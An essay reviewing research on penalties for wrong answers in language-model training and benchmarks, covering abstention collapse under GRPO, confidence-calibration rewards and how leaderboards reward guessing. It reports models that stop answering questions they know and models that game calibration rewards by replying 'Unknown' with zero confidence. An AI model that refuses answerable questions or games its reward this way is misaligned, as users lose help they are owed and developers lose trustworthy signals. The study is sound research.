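Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proposed a theory of this collapse. Suppose a correct answer earns one mark and an error loses 4.5, and a model is 90 percent accurate on half of its training questions and 20 percent accurate on the other half. It should answer the easy half, where it would gain an average of 0.45 marks per question, and skip the hard half, where it would lose an average of 3.4.

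A group of eight responses to a hard question might have 1 right answer, 6 wrong ones and 1 abstention. The average reward is −3.25, and the abstention scores 3.25 marks above it. For an easy question with 6 right answers, 1 wrong one and 1 abstention, the average is 0.19, and the abstention scores 0.19 marks below it. The training signal towards abstaining on the hard question is therefore about 17 times as strong as the signal against abstaining on the easy one.

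The model's tendency to abstain is partly shared across questions, so the hard questions also make it less likely to answer the easy ones. The hard questions would do no harm if the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately.

Once abstentions dominate, little remains to reverse the trend. Let s be the model's chance of answering and v the same chance expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of s/(1 − s). In the theory, each training step changes v in proportion to

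s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the average score from answering and v₀ is the starting value of v. The term with β is an anchor, which developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. It weakens the anchor as much as the reward, so the anchor has little effect once the model rarely answers, which is when it is most needed. Meanwhile the average reward rises from about −1.5 towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

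Collapse requires that answering every question loses marks. With a penalty of 1, answering every question in this example would gain 0.1 marks on average, so the theory predicts no collapse.

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mixture of questions chosen to meet this condition. On 500 other questions that the model could answer well, its median chance of answering fell from almost 100 percent to under 1 percent within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the model kept answering. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the drop.

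A single run with the 7B model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered on most questions. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would wait that long without a reason to expect recovery.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another problem. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent sure, but once it rarely answers, training on these groups reinforces answers that are right just over half the time.

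Wei and colleagues avoided this distortion because their penalty was already 1. Their questions may also have been easy enough to prevent a collapse. On CRAG, one of their four benchmarks, the untrained Llama got 48.8 percent of the questions right and 43.5 percent wrong when it had documents to consult. In the KARL experiments, it got 38.7 percent right and 55.3 percent wrong on Natural Questions, so answering everything would have lost marks overall.

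### A small change in the abstention reward

If the penalty worked as intended, developers could choose how often a model answers by adjusting the reward for abstaining. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and trained a new copy of the model for each abstention reward *a*. Answering should then have a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2.

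When abstaining earned −1, the same as an error, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, it answered far fewer, although it should have skipped only questions it had less than a 5 percent chance of getting right. Raising the reward for abstaining further made little difference.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Answered, Natural Questions | Answered, PopQA | Answered, TriviaQA |
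|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributes to the sudden drop. The researchers used groups of five, and in a group of four errors and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 2 whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.5, because only the order of the rewards matters. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without this division, which may be one reason their penalties produced more distinct models.

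These results also limit the collapse theory, because they show that a hard set of questions does not always make a model stop answering altogether. The model still answered about a fifth of the PopQA questions, although it would probably have got fewer than half of the full set right.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They trained models for accuracy alone and used a separate program to filter out doubtful answers. The best filter used the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer was right. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this filter gave a lower error rate than ternary training in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage came from one of the three models, Qwen3 8B, and the other two did slightly worse on average with the filter.

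Even where the error rates are similar, the filter has a practical advantage because a developer can change its threshold without retraining the model. Ternary training was also no better than a good filter on the untrained model at choosing which questions to decline. With either method, the untrained model had got about 84 percent of the declined questions wrong. Ternary training had fewer errors mainly because it also improved the answers.

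### Adjusting for difficulty or for a requested threshold

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes how strongly training encourages abstention on each question. If a fraction p of the attempted answers in a group is right, the method adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of every abstention. This adds 0.5 when one of four attempts is right and subtracts 0.5 when three are. The adjustment is zero when p is one half, so the break-even probability stays the same.

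On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests with many unanswerable questions, the adjustment improved Llama's abstention scores on 17 of 31 datasets compared with the plain ternary reward, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is a small gain from a single training run. The adjustment may also make the abstention trap worse, because it adds a full point to abstentions in groups with no right answers.

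A more ambitious goal is a single model that follows whatever threshold the user requests. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 14B with a threshold t in each question. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score when the chance of being right was above t. On TriviaQA, the best of four training recipes raised the average score from −0.141 to 0.009, mostly because the model answered 28 percent of the questions instead of 79 percent.

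The model still barely responded to the threshold. Raising it from 65 to 85 percent reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points for a control model that saw the same thresholds but was trained with a fixed reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result when they trained one model on MATH problems with varying penalties. Its abstention rate changed by 8 points across the full range of penalties, while the rates of the separately trained copies differed by 34 points.

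Part of the difficulty is that the threshold t matters only when an answer is compared with an abstention. If all eight responses are answers, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

Terven and colleagues did better when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge its answers. With this selector, the system answered 31 percent of the questions on TriviaQA, got 14.5 percent of those wrong, and scored 0.042. On Natural Questions, which the selector had not been trained on, the system scored −0.012, slightly worse than always abstaining.

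### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. Users or developers can then ignore answers with confidence below any threshold they choose. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the Brier penalty, which is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At 80 percent confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and a wrong one scores 0 − 0.8², or −0.64.

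Like an exam candidate under a proper scoring rule, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. A model that honestly reports a chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it also has an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about sets of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary information. When trained for accuracy alone, the model answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly, with an average gap of 37 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it answered 62.1 percent correctly and the gap fell to 3 points. On six other datasets, the penalty reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, but a high confidence threshold would still have let through many wrong answers.

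The reward for being right is essential. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several confidence rewards on Qwen2.5 3B. Some use the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result instead of the Brier penalty. Under every reward in the table, a model can earn almost exactly zero by giving a useless answer and honestly reporting almost no confidence in it. The second column shows what the model would earn on average by trying a question it has a 40 percent chance of getting right.

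| Reward in training | Average reward for trying | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.40 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Accuracy and Brier penalty | 0.16 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Accuracy and double Brier penalty | −0.08 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy and logarithmic penalty | −0.27 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Logarithmic penalty alone | −0.67 | About 0 | About 0 |

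With either penalty alone, the model answered nearly every question with a reply such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but useless. With the double Brier penalty, attempting an answer raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 50 percent, and accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions.

Che and colleagues recommend weighting accuracy more heavily than calibration. Under the equal weights that Damani and colleagues used, improving from a 0 to a 10 percent chance of success raises the average reward by only 0.01, so the model earns little reward for starting to improve on its hardest questions. With accuracy weighted twice as heavily as calibration, Che and colleagues' 7B model ended up answering 98 percent of the questions it should have, on the same mixture that had made it collapse under a penalty.

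Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained with a direct penalty scored higher on MATH problems than models given confidence training whenever errors lost marks.

### What remains unknown about frontier models

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers that a program could mark. None of the experiments trained a leading commercial model, so they cannot show how such a model would respond to a penalty. A larger model may recognize its own errors better, which would help it decide which questions to skip. The 7B model's recovery also shows that the outcome can change with size, although one run is not enough to establish a trend.

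The condition for collapse could arise in frontier training. Che and colleagues cite a difficult 2025 knowledge test on which at least 33 of more than 36 public frontier models scored below zero with a penalty of 1. Under the theory, training only on such questions would be risky, but developers can mix in easier questions or start with a smaller penalty. Che and colleagues' own test also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Nobody has checked whether the same collapse occurs when a model can reason first and then decline in its own words.

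Frontier models are also trained on many tasks at once, and training a model to be cautious on one task can make it more cautious on others. In the KARL experiments, after ternary training on factual questions, Llama's abstention rate on a set of reasoning problems rose from 2 to 28 percent, and its accuracy on them fell from 64 to 53 percent.

Marking errors become more serious as the penalty rises. Terven and colleagues had a person review 62 answers that their program had marked wrong, and 40 were acceptable. They had not chosen the answers to represent the whole test, so the overall error rate is unknown. If a program rejects 10 percent of right answers and the penalty is 9, a model that is always right averages zero points per answer. For long replies that mix true and false statements, developers would also have to decide what counts as an error before they could set a penalty.

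## Where the comparison between students and models holds and where it fails

A student taking an exam and a language model taking a benchmark should both answer a question when their chance of being right is above the break-even probability. How far the comparison holds beyond that depends on why the examiner sets a penalty, how the penalty changes the test-taker, and what people do with the scores.

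### Correcting for luck or pricing harm

Formula scoring is meant to cancel the expected gain from random guessing, so its penalty for a wrong answer, 1/(C − 1), depends on the number of possible answers, C. As C grows, both the penalty and the break-even probability shrink towards zero.

| Possible answers | Classical penalty | Break-even probability | Right answers from 1,000 blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
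| 4 | 1/3 | 25% | 250 |
| 100 | 1/99 | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1/9,999 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

Many questions people ask chatbots belong in the last row or beyond it. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and all three were wrong. So many phrases fit those four letters that a random one has almost no chance of being right. The classical argument sets the penalty to cancel the expected gain from lucky guesses, so here it gives a penalty of almost zero.

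A right answer to an open-ended question nearly always reflects some knowledge, so accuracy on these questions needs little correction for chance. This is a good reason not to score them with the exam formula.

Models may seldom guess blindly, but the formula still needs the number of answers they are choosing between. The examiner doesn't know that number, and it differs from question to question. If a model had narrowed a date to four candidates, a penalty of a third of a mark would cancel the average gain from picking one at random. But an answer with a 70 percent chance of being wrong would still raise the model's score on average, so the formula would encourage it.

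The penalties that AI researchers propose therefore need a different justification, which is the harm that errors do. Suppose a right answer is worth one unit to the user, an abstention is worth nothing, and an error does h units of harm. The penalty that matches the user's interests is then h, however many possible answers there are. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. If a wrong weight limit does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more than 99 percent sure.

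Some medical educators defend exam penalties in a similar way, but their exams deduct far too little to reflect the harm of a dangerous mistake, so they are almost no help in deciding whether a chatbot should face a penalty of 1, 3 or 9. Sometimes the right penalty is close to zero, such as when a user can run code and see at once whether it works. A failed attempt may then waste only a few seconds, and a refusal could be less useful.

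### Following a rule and being changed by one

A student reads the scoring rule, perhaps practises under it for a few months, and then decides question by question whether to answer. A model that reads a penalty in its prompt is in a similar position. The comparison fails for a model trained under a penalty, because training changes the model itself over many updates. A harsh penalty can make the model stop answering even questions it would almost always get right, which has no close parallel in exams.

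Students and models also have opposite defaults. A student who does nothing leaves a blank, but a model has to learn to abstain because its first stage of training teaches it to continue text plausibly. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically why this training leads to errors even if the text contains none. Under simplifying assumptions, a model whose probabilities fit the text will have an error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors.

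Risk aversion is the best-documented reason why students leave too many blanks. Training rewards a model's average score, which gives it no obvious reason to value the tenth mark less than the first. Models that read a stated penalty mostly made the opposite mistake and answered too often. (One transcript did resemble loss aversion.)

However, students in most of these studies faced penalties of one mark or less, while some of the models faced penalties of up to 100. The closest human evidence comes from certainty-based marking at UCL, where students lost six marks for a confident error, but those with practice rarely lost much through overconfidence. People can evidently cope with large penalties, at least in a subject they have studied.

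The comparison holds better for misreading the rule. Some pupils in the Madrid mathematics contest left blanks where a guess could only help them, and how often Moon's small models abstained at the same threshold changed with the wording. But an examiner can try many wordings on the same model because it starts afresh each time, whereas students remember the questions.

None of the penalty experiments on models measured anything like test anxiety. Researchers could look for a similar effect without settling whether a model feels anything. They could make the model answer every question twice, once under a mild stated penalty and once under a harsh one, and check whether its accuracy is lower under the harsh one.

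The weakness that students and models most clearly share is that they misjudge their chances of being right. Knowing more does not necessarily fix this. Kalai and colleagues observe that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. For a similar reason, strong pupils in Madrid probably faced more close decisions about whether to answer.

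Besides being miscalibrated, both students and models sometimes fail to act on what they know about when to answer. The models that Wang and colleagues tested often answered when their own stated confidence was too low to justify it, and Scott Alexander's classmates refused to guess even after seeing the calculation. A separate program can apply the threshold for a model, but exam candidates have no such help.

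### Ranking by knowledge or by readiness to guess

Penalties for wrong answers on exams can lower the scores of cautious people. Most AI leaderboards have no such penalty, so a model can rank higher by guessing more.

OpenAI's o4-mini outscored GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA until Kalai and colleagues told both models to answer every question. The instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2 to 1.5 percent of questions but raised the share it answered correctly by only 5.8 percentage points. If its accuracy on the questions it had already been answering stayed the same, only about 9 percent of the extra answers were right.

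When the Maastricht researchers made the same check on medical students, about 55 percent of the extra answers were right. The answers GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong nine times out of ten, so abstaining was much better justified for the model than for the students. GPT-5-mini nevertheless ranked behind o4-mini on accuracy because it withheld them.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that does deduct marks for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. If c answers are right, p are partly right and i are wrong, and the model abstains on a questions, the net score is

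100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

This is a penalty of one mark, so the break-even probability is 50 percent. The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate,

i/(p + i + a)

which is better understood as a guessing rate. It covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

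Leading models differ enormously in this rate. In November 2026 it was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The table uses the figures in that October article to estimate how the last three would score under other penalties. (The accuracy of Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and guessing rate.)

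| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, 1 mark off | Score, 3 marks off | Score, 9 marks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 ranks first with no penalty, Carbon with a penalty of 1 or 3, and Argon with a penalty of 9. Caution therefore still affects the ranking when errors are penalized, and the size of the penalty determines how much caution the ranking favours. These estimates assume that the models would give the same answers under every penalty, but they might answer less often if they were told that an error loses nine marks.

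The instructions in AA-Omniscience resemble the ones that Davis criticized in 1967. As Jackson and colleagues describe them, they tell a model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. But under the scoring, answering raises a model's expected score whenever it has a better than 50 percent chance of being right. Suppose a model takes "confident" to mean 90 percent sure and declines 20 questions on which it has a 70 percent chance. An equally knowledgeable model that took the instruction less seriously and answered them would score 8 marks more on average.

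Students' caution seems fairly stable, but that of a company's models can change greatly from one release to the next. Early in 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on net score despite a guessing rate of 88 percent. By September, the guessing rate of Google's newer model, Argon, was 15 percent on the original test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon's accuracy was 50 percent, compared with 54 percent for the earlier model.

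OpenAI reduced guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

One of the main objections to exam penalties is that they disadvantage cautious people. This objection has much less force for models, because a developer can retrain a model that abstains too often, and no candidate loses a university place. A misleading ranking instead harms the people who rely on it to choose a model.

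### What happens after the test

A student who guessed freely on the SAT can still say "I don't know" at work, where the exam's scoring rule no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues describe language models, by contrast, as always in "exam mode". Developers use benchmark scores to guide their work, so a habit of guessing that raises those scores can remain in the models the public uses.

The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models across nine tests, gives some idea of how strong the incentive is. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index, and 1 minus the guessing rate counts for 5 percent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had cut its guessing rate from 59 to 4 percent without losing accuracy, it would have gained 2.75 points. That gain would be useful, since only one point separated Carbon from Opus 5.5,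 but GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall even with the higher rate.

Adding accuracy and the guessing rate together has an odd effect on the best strategy. If A is a model's accuracy and H its guessing rate, answering one more question raises the combined score when the chance of being right is above

1/(3 − 2A − H)

Using the figures in the table, that is about 50 percent for Argon and 83 percent for Opus 5.5. A developer trying to raise this score would need a different threshold for each model, while all exam candidates face the same one.

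Exam candidates also know how wrong answers are marked, while people who ask a chatbot a question rarely specify how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit of open rubrics. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess a lift's weight limit when the user gives no threshold.

One answer is that many people use a model through another company's product, and that company could write a threshold into the model's standing instructions. This would require models to follow thresholds better than the models tested so far have. It would also work badly for a general chatbot, which receives both trivial and dangerous questions.

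In conversation, a model can also do more than answer or leave a blank. It can say "I would guess 1987, but check", or ask what the user means. Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into right, wrong and abstaining deliberately simple, and they want evaluations to handle hedged replies too.

### Implications for benchmarks

Benchmarks should publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model. The leader in the table changes with the penalty for wrong answers, and these counts let users apply a penalty that fits their own work. Testers also need to repeat the measurement for each release. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon in Google's Gemini app in November 2026, less than two months after Artificial Analysis published Argon's first results.

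The size of a penalty should be based on the estimated harm of an error in a particular use, not on the number of possible answers. The classical penalty shrinks as that number grows, so it almost vanishes for open-ended questions. Where users can easily check the result, designers can reasonably leave errors unpenalized.

A benchmark that penalizes errors should state the confidence threshold as a number, since "confident" could mean 50 percent or 90 percent. It should also average results over several wordings, because Moon's paraphrases changed abstention more than the threshold did.

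Testers can separate knowledge from caution by asking every question a second time and requiring an answer. Kalai and colleagues did this and found that GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right than o4-mini when both had to answer. The forced answers also show how often the withheld answers would have been right, which an examiner needs to know to judge whether a model abstains too much.

Every ranking that penalizes wrong answers should include the score of a hypothetical model that always abstains. In 2025 that model would have ranked fourth of the 36 on AA-Omniscience, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. By late 2026 the leaders scored around 50, so it would no longer rank near the top, but it would still earn 5 of the 15 Intelligence Index points that depend on this test.

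Marking errors matter more under a high penalty, so answer keys need careful checking. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026, Argon's guessing rate fell from 15 to 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51 to 50 percent. The revision corrected ambiguous and faulty questions, but it also removed easy ones and added new ones, so the cause of the changes is uncertain. But faulty questions would distort the rate most for a model that makes few real errors.

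For long tasks, designers need to distinguish a bad result from an honest decision to stop. On a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, one serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This discourages careless errors in work that would otherwise pass. But a model that stops also gets zero, so it has no reason to stop when it is unsure, as under number-right scoring. Some credit for stopping, or a negative score for a serious hallucination, would give it a reason.

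Finally, some questions should state no scoring rule, because users rarely state one. A benchmark could pair low-stakes questions with equally difficult ones where an error would be dangerous, and check whether the model abstains more often on the dangerous ones.
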